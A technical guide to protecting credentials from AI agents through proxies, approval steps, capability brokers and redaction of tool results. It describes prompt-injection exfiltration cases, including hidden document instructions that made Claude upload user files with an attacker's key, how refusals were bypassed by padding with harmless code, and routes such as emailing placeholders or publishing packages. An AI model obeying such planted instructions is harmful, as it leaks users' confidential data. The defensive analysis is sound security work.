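Rate limits reduce the damage an agent can do before someone notices. By default, Permit.io's gateway allows each agent 600 requests a minute to one host and 1,200 to one domain. If the gateway can't reach the store where it keeps the counts, it lets requests through uncounted, so the company tells operators not to treat the limit as a security boundary.

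A limit of 600 requests a minute is far too high for actions that change something. An operator could allow ten new issues an hour and keep the normal limit for read requests. The proxy should refuse write requests when the counter fails.

Some actions are risky enough to need a person's approval. Kenney and colleagues list transfers, deletion, publication outside the organization, changes to permissions and bulk exports, among others. The proxy should attach the credential only after the person approves the action.

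The order in which a proxy checks its approval rules affects which requests need a person's decision. human.tech's *Policies & Approval* describes a proxy that first checks for addresses that always need approval, then for addresses it can approve automatically, and finally checks the HTTP method. An operator can therefore approve everything under `/repos/example/app/` automatically but require a person's decision for `/repos/example/app/keys`. If the proxy checked the automatic approvals first, it would approve requests to `/repos/example/app/keys` without asking anyone.

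People approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so an operator should ask for approval rarely. Sandboxing reduces the need to ask, and Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts after it added a sandbox to Claude Code. The approval message should show the actual host, account and content of the request rather than rely on the agent's explanation, because an agent compromised by prompt injection would write a reassuring one.

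A second model can make some of these decisions instead. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to approve commands. Anthropic says it stops about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Roughly one in six of the unwanted actions still gets through, so Anthropic recommends auto mode only in addition to a sandbox.

Permit.io's gateway also has the agent describe its task in exactly twelve words at the start of each session, and automatically blocks the agent if the description differs sharply from earlier ones. An attacker could presumably tell the agent to repeat its old description, so this check seems more useful for catching accidents than deliberate attacks.

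### Permissions at the service

The operator should also give the credential as few permissions as possible. GitHub's fine-grained tokens can cover a single repository and allow access to issues but not to code. GitHub enforces these limits itself, so they still apply if the proxy has a bad rule or someone steals the token. The limits also apply to GraphQL requests, which a proxy can tell apart only by reading the body.

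Service permissions are often broad. On GitHub, permission to write issues covers creating, editing and closing them, but a proxy can restrict the agent to creating them. It makes sense to use both service permissions and proxy rules.

The agent must not be able to choose or change its own limits. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* describes an open-source product from the security company Tuskira that groups permissions into profiles. If the operator doesn't tie an agent's key to a profile, the agent can name any profile in a request header. Permit.io avoids this by tying each agent's token to exactly one set of rules, according to its *Workflows & Rules* guide. Varlock refuses an agent's request to reload edited rules, but it recognises the agent by markers that the agent can remove. The rules need the same protection from the agent as the vault's files.

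### One rule and four requests

The following configuration adapts an example from fnox's documentation. It lets an agent list and create issues in one repository, `example/app`.

```toml
[proxy]
egress = "strict"

[[proxy.rules]]
domain = "api.github.com"
paths = ["/repos/example/app/issues"]
methods = ["GET", "POST"]
header = "authorization"
secret = "GITHUB_TOKEN"
```

`strict` makes fnox refuse any host without a rule. The rule gives the host, path, methods and insertion point. A separate entry in the same file sets 1Password as the source of `GITHUB_TOKEN`. Suppose the agent sends four requests, each with the placeholder in the `Authorization` header.

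| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `GET https://api.github.com/repos/example/app/issues` | Allowed | Everything matches, and GitHub returns the open issues |
| `POST https://api.github.com/repos/example/app/issues` | Allowed | Everything matches, and GitHub creates an issue |
| `POST https://api.github.com/repos/example/app/keys` | Refused | The path isn't on the list; the request would add a key that outlasts the session |
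| `GET https://api.github.com.example.net/repos/example/app/issues` | Refused | The host only looks like GitHub's |

The rule will also refuse some legitimate requests. `gh issue create` will fail because it uses the GraphQL address. Requests for later pages of a project's issues will fail because GitHub gives those pages addresses that start with `/repositories/` and a number, which the rule doesn't permit. fnox logs each refused request with the reason, so the operator can add the missing paths one at a time. Permitting every path instead would let the agent add keys too.

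The second request is still risky, because the rule doesn't check what the agent writes in the issue. The configuration also has no rate limit or approval step, so the operator would have to add those elsewhere.

### When a permitted host returns the secret

Destination binding controls where the token goes, but the host that receives it can send it back.

A debugging address such as `httpbin.org/headers`, or an error page that repeats the request's headers, can return the real token even when the request fully complies with the rule. Varlock tells users to assume that any agent able to reach such a host can recover the secret, and to bind secrets only to hosts they trust not to return them. If a host has both useful and risky paths, the operator should permit only the useful ones. Filtering replies is a reasonable backup, but it misses some encoded copies of the token.

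The second route takes two requests and works only if the proxy replaces placeholders in request bodies. Suppose an agent uses an online notebook, and an attacker injects text that gets the agent to save a note containing the placeholder. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key, so the saved note contains the key. The agent can then open the note and read it. If the attacker has access to the notebook, they can read the key directly.

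Varlock gives the example of an email service. The agent emails the placeholder to the attacker, and the proxy replaces it with the real key on the way to the mail server. The key arrives in the attacker's inbox, and the proxy's filter on replies can't catch it because no reply contains it. The defence is to insert the credential only in the authentication header. If a service expects the credential in the body, the rule should allow the substitution only in one named field at one path, and that path should not store, forward or display what it receives.

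A redirect is a reply that directs the client to another address, which may be on a different host. If the proxy follows redirects automatically and keeps the `Authorization` header, it can send the real token to a host the operator never approved. The proxy should instead return the redirect to the client and check the client's next request like any other. In the example above, fnox would refuse a redirected request to any host other than `api.github.com`.

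If the key is in the URL, the service may copy the whole URL into the redirect's `Location` header, which gives the client the real key even if it doesn't follow the redirect. fnox replaces a query-string key if it appears in a reply, but recommends sending the key in a header where the service permits it.

### The Claude Cowork case

An attacker can also steal data through a permitted host by supplying their own credential. This happened with Anthropic's products, and the problem became public before Claude Cowork existed.

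*Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, examined the network access that Anthropic had added to Claude's tool for running code. The default setting permitted only a short list of sites, most of them for installing software. The list also included `api.anthropic.com`, where anyone with an Anthropic account can upload files.

In a post, Johann Rehberger describes hiding instructions in a document. They told Claude to save a user's recent conversation to a file and upload it with the attacker's API key, and the file then appeared in the attacker's account. Claude often refused when it saw the key. Disguising the key didn't reliably prevent these refusals, but adding a lot of harmless code, such as `print('Hello, world')`, did.

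Rehberger reported the problem on October 25. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, then said on October 30 that this had been a mistake and that such reports were in scope. Rehberger had suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, in January 2026 with the same weakness. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison (2026) linked to on January 14. In PromptArmor's demonstration:

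1. A user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The user uploads a Word file that appears to contain a skill for analysing property. It also contains instructions in white, one-point text.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the documents with the skill.
4. The hidden instructions make Claude run `curl`, a command-line tool for web requests. It uploads the largest available file to Anthropic's file service with the attacker's API key.
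5. The attacker opens the file from their own account. It contains financial figures and partial social security numbers.

Cowork never asked the user for approval. PromptArmor first used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but in a second test with a different document it also got Claude Opus 4.5 to upload customer records. At the time, Anthropic advised users to look out for suspicious actions. Willison objected that this advice was unfair to people who aren't programmers, and he was right, because the white text was hard to see.

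The attacker didn't need any of the user's credentials. Cowork's network proxy let the upload through because its destination, `api.anthropic.com`, was on the proxy's allowlist. Anthropic's engineers later wrote that they had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but that each entry gives the agent every function available at that address.

Anthropic fixed this with another proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine, which decrypts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the session's own token. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The token belongs to one session and has limited permissions, and Anthropic can revoke it without logging the user out. The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish an upload from Cowork from one sent by any other program.

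The fix covers one service, but many permitted hosts let anyone open an account. If an operator permits `registry.npmjs.org` so that the agent can install JavaScript packages, an attacker could supply a token for their own npm account and have the agent publish private files as a package. fnox's list of hosts permitted without credentials doesn't prevent this, because fnox relays those connections without reading them. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could permit only GET requests, which are enough to install packages.

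Docker's proxy overwrites the authentication header, which also stops an attacker's key from working, but only when the service reads the credential from that header. A pre-signed storage link carries its permission in the URL, so the proxy also has to check the rest of the request or block hosts where the attacker could own storage.

### A broker that grants one kind of action

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, April 2026) applies Hardy's idea of a capability to agents. Its prototype broker keeps the credentials and gives the agent permission for one kind of action at a time.

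The agent first opens a session with the broker over a Unix socket, and the kernel identifies the calling process. The agent then asks for permission to do something specific, such as send POST requests to `/v1/chat/completions` on `api.example.com`, using a named key and a fixed request format. The broker checks the operator's policy and, if the action is allowed, returns a handle that refers to that permission.

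The agent sends the handle with the content of each request. The broker checks that the handle belongs to this session, hasn't expired and has uses left. Each request also carries an increasing number, a random value and the time, so an attacker can't reuse an old request. A stolen handle doesn't work in another session, though text injected into the original session can still make the agent use it.

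For web requests, CapSeal checks the method, host, path, size and headers, and compares the body with the agreed format. It rejects any authorization header the agent supplies, which would have stopped the Cowork upload. But a fixed format doesn't determine what the agent writes in a text field, so an attacker could still put private data in one.

CapSeal handles SSH by running the command itself. The permission specifies the server, the user, the beginning of the command, the number of arguments and the maximum size of the output. CapSeal also checks the server's public key against the one in the permission. Unlike a forwarded SSH socket, this can limit the agent to a few commands on one server, but developers have to change any workflow that expects a forwarded socket. Fixing only the beginning of a command is a weak restriction on programs such as `find`, whose later arguments can start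 other programs. Operators should instead permit a script that does one job.

The agent proposes the scope of each permission, so a prompt-injected agent will ask for a broader one. CapSeal therefore depends on a policy that the operator wrote in advance. If that policy approved every request, CapSeal would still hide the key but would do little to prevent its misuse.

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines that gave the agent its secrets directly. They used scripted tasks with fixed prompts and measured the share of runs with each result.

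| Result | Both baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leaked | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SSH key leaked | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorized use over HTTP or SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate request completed | 1.000 | 1.000 |

CapSeal did better only on HTTP key leakage. This confirms that the prototype works as designed, but it isn't surprising, because the agent never had the key and so couldn't print it.

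The study shows no benefit against unauthorized use, because neither baseline allowed any. The reported confidence interval of 0 to 3.7% corresponds to about 100 runs for each result. To show that CapSeal prevents misuse, the researchers would need attacks that succeed without it. Mellafe Zuvic's payout test is more informative, because LangChain carried out the unauthorized call, whereas ScopeGate blocked it.

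CapSeal added very little delay. Going through the broker instead of connecting directly raised the median time for an HTTP request from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds, and for an SSH command from 7.470 to 7.678 milliseconds. The tests used local servers and an SSH connection that was already open, with no model running. A request over the internet usually takes tens of milliseconds or more, so an extra 0.15 would be hard to notice. If the policy requires human approval, waiting for the person will take far longer than the broker's delay.

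## Remove known secret values from tool results

A credential proxy or broker protects only the secrets that go through it, but tool results can contain others. The usual second defence is redaction, which replaces secret values in text before the model reads it.

Some secrets, such as the password in a test configuration, never go through the proxy. Others come back in a service's reply, or are already in project files, old logs and Git history.

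*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives an example from an audit of agent session logs. A debugging command used `ps` to list running processes, and the output included the full command line of an experiment, which set `AZURE_OPENAI_KEY` and contained the real key as a fallback value. Nobody had asked for the key, but it became part of the transcript sent to the model provider.

Redaction keeps a secret from the model but not from the agent's processes. By the time a harness receives a command's output, the command has already had the secret in its memory and could have sent it anywhere. When the proxy inserts the secret, it can catch a returned token earlier by filtering replies, as Docker and Varlock do.

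### The exact-match algorithm

Exact-match redaction replaces every occurrence of a value that the operator already knows. It has four steps:

1. Load the names and values of the secrets, leaving out very short values.
2. Sort the values by length, longest first.
3. Search the text and replace each match with a marker that contains the secret's name.
4. Pass only the new text on to the model, the transcript and the logs.

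In Python, the first three steps fit in a few lines:

```python
import re

def make_redactor(secrets):        # {"GITHUB_TOKEN": "the value", ...}
    names = {v: name for name, v in secrets.items() if len(v) >= 8}
    if not names:
        return lambda text: text
    longest_first = sorted(names, key=len, reverse=True)
    pattern = re.compile("|".join(re.escape(v) for v in longest_first))
    return lambda text: pattern.sub(
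        lambda m: f"[SECRET:{names[m[0]]}]", text)
```

The search order matters when one secret begins with another. If an old password is `blue-heron-42` and the new one is `blue-heron-42-Xk9p`, a redactor that searches for the old one first turns the new one into `[SECRET:OLD_PASSWORD]-Xk9p`, which exposes the new password's last characters. Searching for all the values in one pass prevents the redactor from changing its own markers. With separate searches, a later search for the password `password` would match part of the marker `[SECRET:db_password]`.

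A marker that names the secret is more useful than a plain `[REDACTED]`. Sim, which makes a platform for agent workflows, replaces a Stripe key with `{{STRIPE_KEY}}`. If a request fails, the operator can tell from the log which credential was involved, in case it has to be replaced.

Tool results are often structured data, so the redactor has to search nested fields as well as the top level. Condukt, an Elixir library for building agents, converts these results to JSON text before redacting them. This finds most nested secrets, but JSON writes a line break as `\n`, so a private key that spans several lines no longer matches its stored value. Redacting each string before the conversion avoids this problem.

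The builder also has to decide which secrets to load into the redactor. Sim searches only for secrets that the current run has used, which reduces accidental matches, but it would presumably miss a key that Sim hadn't supplied and the agent found in a project file. Loading every secret in the vault catches more. The redactor should also keep searching for an old value after someone replaces it, at least until the service has revoked it, because copies may remain in logs and files.

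A harness can add values from a project's `.env` file to the redactor's list when a session starts, but it shouldn't add all of them. Such files often contain settings like `NODE_ENV=production`, and the redactor would then replace the word "production" everywhere. It is safer to load only the values of variables whose names contain words such as `KEY`, `TOKEN`, `SECRET` or `PASSWORD`, and let the operator correct the list.

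### Secrets split across chunks of output

If a harness displays output while a command is still running, it receives the text in chunks, and a secret can start in one chunk and end in the next. Neither chunk contains the whole value, so a redactor that checks them separately will miss it.

The solution is to hold back the last L − 1 characters, where L is the length of the longest secret. A secret that has only partly arrived has at most L − 1 characters in the buffer, so all of them are held back.

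Suppose the only secret is `tok_9fK2mQ7x`, which has 12 characters, so the redactor holds back 11. The output arrives in two chunks, `login ok, token=tok_9fK` and then `2mQ7x expires 10:00`.

| Event | Text in the buffer | Passed on | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chunk arrives | `login ok, token=tok_9fK` | `login ok, to` | `ken=tok_9fK` |
| Second chunk arrives | `ken=tok_9fK2mQ7x expires 10:00` | `ken=[SECRET:API_TOKEN] ex` | `pires 10:00` |
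| Command ends | `pires 10:00` | `pires 10:00` | Nothing |

If a match begins inside the held-back text, the redactor has to wait for the next chunk even if the match looks complete, because it could be the start of a longer secret. When the command ends, the redactor searches the remaining text once more and releases it.

This method delays the display. If a program prints `Continue? ` and waits for an answer, all ten characters would stay in the buffer in this example. The delay is much worse if one of the secrets is a private key, which can have thousands of characters. A more careful redactor holds back text only if the end of the buffer matches the beginning of a secret, so it usually holds back nothing.

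If the model receives the result only after the command ends, the harness can redact the complete text for the model and use the streaming version for the live display. It should redact before it shortens a long result to save space, because a cut in the middle of a secret leaves a fragment that won't match the stored value.

### Where redaction has to happen

The best place to redact a tool result is where it leaves the sandbox, before any program makes a copy. If the harness saves the raw result and redacts only the copy it sends to the model, the secret is still on disk.

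The Condukt library's general redactors rewrite text just before it goes to the model provider, but the original stays in the session's stored history. If a builder registers secrets for a session, Condukt also removes their exact values from tool results before storing those results. A key that only a general pattern would catch stays in the history. Condukt doesn't redact system prompts, project instructions such as `CLAUDE.md`, or the model's own output, so a key in an instruction file goes to the provider unchanged.

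In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured leaks through channels that users don't normally see. They tested OpenClaw and two related systems, NemoClaw and SeClaw, each with five models. Each of 406 tasks ran in a new container with marked fake credentials. A program then searched for the markers in nine places: the agent's reply, outgoing messages, a log of calls to simulated Google services, memory, the Gateway's log, configuration files, workspace files, webhook payloads (messages that one service sends automatically to another) and the output of scheduled jobs.

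All three systems masked recognisable credentials in the text that people see, but wrote them unmasked to the log file. In ten tasks that tested the effect of this, the user makes an ordinary request for the agent to read the recent logs and list its earlier tool calls. The agent then reads the credentials from the log back into its context and prints them in its reply.

Changing a tool can also move a leak to another channel. In OpenClaw, the agent wrote notifications as free text, and some models left the credentials out. SeClaw uses a notification tool with a required `body` field, and the credentials appeared in that field. Checking only the reply would have missed this, so the harness also has to redact what the agent sends through its tools.

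In the 146 tasks about data that crosses a boundary, the success rate of attacks on OpenClaw ranged from 8.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.8% with GPT-5.4. The low rate for Opus is a little misleading, because about a third of the credentials, weighted by severity, still leaked. Its average score was 0.67 out of 1, and each credential that leaks anywhere lowers the score by that credential's weight. These figures include leaks in the visible reply, and Niu and colleagues don't say how often credentials leaked only through other channels. They tested versions from March 2026, so OpenClaw's logging may have changed since.

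Secrets need to be kept out of the agent's memory as well as its logs. In another group of tasks, the user asks the agent to debug a connection and save the main findings for later. The agent saves the password with them, and a later session loads it. Redacting the tool result would normally prevent this, but a user can also paste a secret directly into the chat. The harness should therefore also check memory entries and outgoing messages for secrets before it writes or sends them.

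Sim stores files, tables and memories with an encrypted record of whether they may contain a secret. If a run is about to send out data and Sim can't tell whether it may contain a secret, Sim withholds the data. Sim still lets runs read data saved before it kept these records, because refusing would lock teams out of their own tables, and it adds an entry to an audit log when this happens. This is a reasonable compromise, but a secret in that older data can still get back into a run.

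### The redactor also holds the secrets

An exact-match redactor must hold the secret values it searches for, so it is as attractive a target as the vault. Running it inside the sandbox would give the agent access to every secret, including many that the job didn't need.

The redactor should run outside the sandbox, under an account that the agent's commands can't use. The vault's machine or container is a good place for it. The program that collects a command's output sends the text to the redactor through a socket and gets back only the redacted version. Putting the redactor in the harness is simpler, but shell commands that run under the harness's account might then be able to read the redactor's secrets.

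A redactor can also work without plaintext values by storing the length and cryptographic hash of each secret. It can then hash every piece of the output that has one of those lengths and compare the results with the stored hashes. An attacker who steals the hashes can't recover a long random token from them, but can find a weak password by hashing guesses. This method is also slower than searching for plaintext values, since a million characters and five different lengths require about five million hashes.

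### How short a secret can be

The redactor also removes harmless text that happens to be identical to a secret. How often this happens depends mainly on the secret's length. A text of N random characters has about N places where a secret could start. If the secret has n characters and each could be any of A symbols, the chance of a match at one place is 1/Aⁿ, so the expected number of accidental matches is about N/Aⁿ.

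A four-digit code would appear by chance about 1,000,000/10⁴ = 100 times in a million random digits, so the redactor would damage about a hundred harmless numbers. For a secret of eight upper- and lowercase letters and digits, the alphabet size A is 62, and the chance of an accidental match in a million random characters is about 5 in a billion.

| Length of the secret | Digits only | Hexadecimal (16 symbols) | Mixed letters and digits |
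|---|---|---|---|
| 4 characters | 100 | 15 | 0.07 |
| 6 characters | 1 | 0.06 | 0.00002 |
| 8 characters | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.000000005 |

The table gives the expected matches in a million random characters of the same kind as the secret.

Sim replaces secret values of eight or more characters wherever they appear and leaves shorter ones unchanged. This limit is about right for numeric codes, since an eight-digit code would match by accident roughly once per 100 million digits. Six characters would be enough for random letters and digits, but a single limit is easier to explain and test, and most API keys are much longer than eight characters.

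Real text isn't random, so the formula underestimates how often a secret chosen by a person will match other text. `20261007` has eight digits, but it is also a date that might appear on every line of a log. `postgres` has eight letters, and a developer who uses it as a database password will find the database's name replaced throughout the agent's tool results. The right response is to change the password, which is also easy to guess.

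Redacting very short secrets wouldn't hide them from an attacker anyway. An agent could print every number from 0000 to 9999 and see which one the redactor replaced. This doesn't work on eight random letters and digits, because there are about 218 trillion possibilities. A PIN should therefore stay with a broker that enters it for the agent, since under Sim's rule any tool that prints the PIN will show it to the model.

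### Finding secrets by their shape

Exact matching misses a secret if the redactor doesn't have its value. Pattern-based redaction looks for text with the format of a secret, such as the prefix that GitHub puts on its tokens or the line that opens a private key. It can find a key in an old log even if that key was never in a vault.

*redact* (2026), a Go package, uses patterns to mask secrets in server logs and code changes before a model reads them. It masks only clear cases and keeps the field name, so a model can still tell that a password changed. Its documentation describes redaction as a mitigation and recommends keeping secrets out of logs in the first place.

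Patterns miss secrets with unusual formats. A database password can be any string. The key in Xia and Park's example was inside a shell expression, and a scanner that looks for simple assignments such as `api_key=...` could overlook it. Broader patterns catch more secrets but also mask harmless identifiers. For example, an AWS secret access key has 40 characters and no fixed prefix. A rule that masks every 40-character string would also mask Git commit identifiers, which a coding agent needs.

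In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes both kinds of error in his own software, which records agent runs for auditors. Three of its rules matched any token of a certain length and destroyed three of nine harmless test strings on every run. After he repaired the rules, the software redacted all 14 types of credential in the test and kept all nine harmless strings.

In an earlier test, NovaFabric missed a planted token in all ten runs of one scenario, and two other scenarios used to measure redaction contained no secrets. Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew the result and blamed the test data, because the missed token wasn't in a format the rules supported. That is a fair reason to discard the measurement, but a real secret in an unsupported format would also be missed. The later result shows that the repaired rules work on the formats they cover. However, that test was small, was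 run by the developer, and used stored records instead of text on its way to a model.

Exact matching and patterns work well together. Condukt searches for the session's known secrets first, then applies its patterns for emails, private keys and common API tokens to the remaining text. This order lets it replace each known secret with a marker that includes the secret's name.

### What four harnesses mask

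An agent's harness may not already remove known secrets from tool results. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) compared two general-purpose agents, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, with two coding agents, OpenCode and Claude Code. The researchers were designing decoy servers that identify the software behind an attack, and one clue was how each harness changes credentials in tool results before the model reads them.

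| Credential in the tool result | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Shown whole | Partly masked | Shown whole | Shown whole |
| Signed token with two parts | Partly masked | Shown whole | Shown whole | Shown whole |
| Signed token with three parts | Partly masked | Partly masked | Shown whole | Shown whole |

OpenCode and Claude Code masked nothing. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent each missed a credential that the other caught, because they use different patterns. OpenClaw recognises a password by its position in a URL such as `https://user:password@host`, while Hermes Agent recognises keys and signed tokens by their format, wherever they appear.

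Hermes Agent keeps the first six and last four characters of a masked value, and OpenClaw's output has the same form. How much this reveals depends on the secret. A classic GitHub token starts with `ghp_` followed by 36 more characters, and the mask leaves 30 of those unknown. If a harness masked a 12-character password in the same way, only two characters would remain unknown. If the password contained only letters and digits, an attacker would need at most 3,844 guesses.

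A partial mask can also identify the harness. Hermes Agent marks the removed characters with three dots, while OpenClaw uses the single ellipsis character. If an agent tries to log in with the masked credential, the server's operator can see which form it contains. Pasquini and colleagues combined this clue with others, such as how long a harness waits for a slow command, and identified the right harness in 92% of runs. A hostile website could use the same method to choose an attack that suits the harness. A full marker such as `[SECRET:GITHUB_TOKEN]` may also identify the harness, but it reveals no part of the token.

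### Damage to the agent's work

Redaction can break the agent's task. Suppose an agent reads a configuration file that contains a mail server's key, and the redactor replaces the key with `[SECRET:MAIL_KEY]`. The agent changes the timeout on another line and writes the whole file back. The file now contains the marker instead of the key, so the application can no longer send mail.

The harness can prevent this by refusing to write any file whose new text contains a marker. The error message should tell the model to change only the lines it needs to. The system prompt should explain the markers, since a model might otherwise mistake one for an unfinished setting and try to fix it.

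If the credential proxy manages the secret, the redactor can replace it with the proxy's placeholder. A command the agent copies from a log will still work, because the proxy puts the real value into the authentication header. This is safe only if the proxy inserts the credential nowhere else.

SlotGuard replaces each secret with a fake value in the same format. A fake API key has the same length and kinds of characters as a real one, so an address or command that contains it still has the right form. SlotGuard keeps a table of real and fake values outside the model's context and restores the real one when a local tool needs it. It also hides the private parts of file paths and keeps the useful parts, so `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`.

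Xia and Park compared four versions of the same 200 tasks. One used the original text, one used generic markers, one used markers that name the type of value, and one used SlotGuard. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

| Model | Original text | Generic markers | Typed markers | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
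| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

The drop to 2.5% doesn't show how much harm redacting only credentials would cause, because the markers also replaced file paths, which an agent needs for almost everything it does. A second test with 160 tasks had a similar outcome, but it was entirely about choosing the right file. The best evidence on secrets is a test in which a small model completed ten of 12 tasks with the full version of SlotGuard and six without the fake credentials. That suggests that the fake credentials help, but 12 tasks are too few to say how much.

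Replacing credentials with realistic fake values didn't reduce leaks compared with typed markers. In 200 artificial sessions with 852 planted credentials, each method left 23.5% of the credentials exposed. These were all 200 of the credentials that the researchers had split into pieces. The rate fell to zero only when SlotGuard also kept a record of related values during the session. Nobody in these tests was actively trying to recover the secrets.

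SlotGuard is designed for a user who trusts the local machine but doesn't want the model provider to store private data. It gives local tools the real credential, so a malicious script that receives the credential can still steal it, and Xia and Park say that their system can't stop theft through prompt injection. Fake values also make mistakes harder to notice, because a fake key in a configuration file looks like a real key that has stopped working, while a person who finds `[SECRET:MAIL_KEY]` there knows at once what went wrong.

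## Account for encoded, split and derived secrets that redaction misses

Exact-match redaction finds a secret only if it appears in the text verbatim. Ordinary programs often change a secret's characters when they store, send or display it, and a hostile program can change them on purpose. A few extra patterns catch most of the ordinary changes, but no list of patterns covers every change a hostile program can make.

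An encoded secret in a tool result is still a leak, because anyone who gets the transcript can decode it, and the model often can too.

### Accidental changes

Suppose a database password is the 20-character dummy value `blue"heron/42+Xk9p&Q`. Each of these everyday events puts it into a tool result in a form the redactor doesn't recognise.

| Event | What the tool result contains |
|---|---|
| A service returns the password in JSON | `blue\"heron/42+Xk9p&Q` |
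| A program puts it in a web address | `blue%22heron%2F42%2BXk9p%26Q` |
| A program wraps its output after ten characters | `blue"heron` on one line and `/42+Xk9p&Q` on the next |
| A debug log prints the login header for the user `bot` | `Ym90OmJsdWUiaGVyb24vNDIrWGs5cCZR` |

JSON marks the end of a string with a quotation mark, so one inside the string needs a backslash before it. Web addresses use `/`, `+` and `&` for other purposes, so programs replace each with a percent sign and a two-digit code. The redactor can compute both forms when it loads the password and add them to its list. The list needs a few versions of each, because some JSON libraries also escape the slash or the ampersand, and some programs write `%2f` instead of `%2F`.

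An operator who can choose the password can avoid both problems by using only letters and digits, which JSON and web addresses leave unchanged. A random password of twenty letters and digits is still far too hard to guess.

To catch a password that wraps across lines, the redactor can search a copy of the text with the line breaks removed, then mask the matching parts of the original. This fails if the program also inserts a table border or line number in the middle of the password.

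The login header is harder to redact because Basic authentication encodes `bot:` and the password together in base64. The base64 form of the password alone, `Ymx1ZSJoZXJvbi80MitYazlwJlE=`, doesn't appear in the header, so adding it to the list wouldn't help.

Base64 also appears in configuration files. Kubernetes, for example, requires base64 for values in the `data` field of its Secret objects. In *Filtered Sensitive Variables not masked in logs*, a user of Octopus Deploy, a tool for releasing software, reported that Octopus masked the plain value in its logs but printed the encoded one. The user fixed this by switching to the `stringData` field, which accepts plain text, so Octopus could recognise and mask the value.

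### Three patterns for base64

Base64 encodes three bytes (24 bits) at a time as four characters, each representing six bits. The encoded form of a secret therefore depends on where the secret starts within a group of three bytes.

Let r be the number of bytes that come before the secret in its first group, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and let L be the secret's length in bytes. Counting from the start of that group, the secret takes up the bits from 8r to 8(r + L). A base64 character is the same in every text only if all six of its bits belong to the secret. The characters at either end may also contain bits from the neighbouring text, so the redactor has to ignore them. The number of characters that depend on the secret alone is:

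```
floor(8(r + L) / 6) - ceil(8r / 6)
```

For the 20-byte password, this gives 26 − 0 when r is 0, 28 − 2 when r is 1, and 29 − 3 when r is 2. The result is 26 each time. In a login header, r depends on the length of the username:

| Username | r | The 26 characters to search for |
|---|---|---|
| `ci` | 0 | `Ymx1ZSJoZXJvbi80MitYazlwJl` |
| `bot` | 1 | `JsdWUiaGVyb24vNDIrWGs5cCZR` |
| `user` | 2 | `ibHVlImhlcm9uLzQyK1hrOXAmU` |

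The pattern for `bot` is the end of the header in the earlier table. These three patterns find the password after any username, and anywhere in a longer file that a program has encoded as a whole. Each covers 156 of the password's 160 bits. If the redactor masks only the 26 characters, the adjacent characters reveal at most the other four bits, which is harmless for a long secret.

A builder can compute the patterns with a short function:

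```python
import base64

def base64_cores(secret):                  # the secret as bytes
    cores = []
    for r in range(3):
        encoded = base64.b64encode(b"x" * r + secret).decode()
        start = -(-8 * r // 6)             # rounds up
        end = 8 * (r + len(secret)) // 6   # rounds down
        cores.append(encoded[start:end])
    return cores
```

The method comes from malware detection. Lee Holmes' *Searching for Content in Base-64 Strings* describes it, and YARA-X, a tool that searches files for suspicious patterns, uses it. The expected patterns for `foobar` in YARA-X's tests are eight, seven and seven characters long, which matches the formula.

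Ignoring the edge characters can cause false matches. According to VirusTotal's *Text patterns*, a search for "This program cannot" in the older YARA 4 could also match "Dhis program cannow". This is acceptable in a redactor, because a near-copy of a random password almost never appears by chance.

URL-safe base64 replaces `+` and `/` with `-` and `_`, so a pattern that contains either character needs a second form. Windows programs often store text with two bytes per character, which changes the encoded result completely, and Holmes advises searching for that version too. Many programs also break base64 into lines, often after 76 characters, so the redactor should search the copy without line breaks here too.

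### Secrets inside secrets, and new ones made from them

Services that run builds and tests have masked secrets in their logs for years, so their documentation is a good source on how masking fails. GitHub Actions masks every secret that a job uses. According to GitHub's security guide for a server edition retired in July 2024, the masking looks for exact matches and for common encodings such as base64. GitHub's current *Secrets* page warns that masking "is not guaranteed" because a program can transform a value in many ways.

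Storing several values as a single secret is a common mistake. If an operator saves `{"user": "bot", "password": "blue-heron-42"}` as one entry, the redactor searches for the whole line and misses the password when a program extracts and prints it. Microsoft's *Set secret variables* gives the same warning for Azure Pipelines, Microsoft's build service, and GitHub's *Secrets reference* also advises against structured values.

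The operator should store each value as a separate secret. Datadog, a monitoring company, has a rule that searches GitHub workflow files for `fromJSON` applied to a secret, since this function extracts a field that GitHub won't recognise as a secret. Checking the files before a job runs takes little effort and finds the mistake before anything leaks. The rule misses scripts that do the same extraction in another language.

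A program can also use one secret to get another, for example by signing a login token with a private key or exchanging a password for a session token. Exact matching can't find the new token because it has no text in common with the old secret, but anyone who reads it can use it. GitHub tells users to register such tokens and encoded copies as secrets when they create them. GitHub's *About secrets* documents the `::add-mask::` command, which adds a value to the redaction list for the rest of the job.

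An agent's harness could offer the same function to tools that run outside the sandbox. Commands inside the sandbox shouldn't have it, because a hostile script could register common words such as `error` and make the agent's tool results unreadable.

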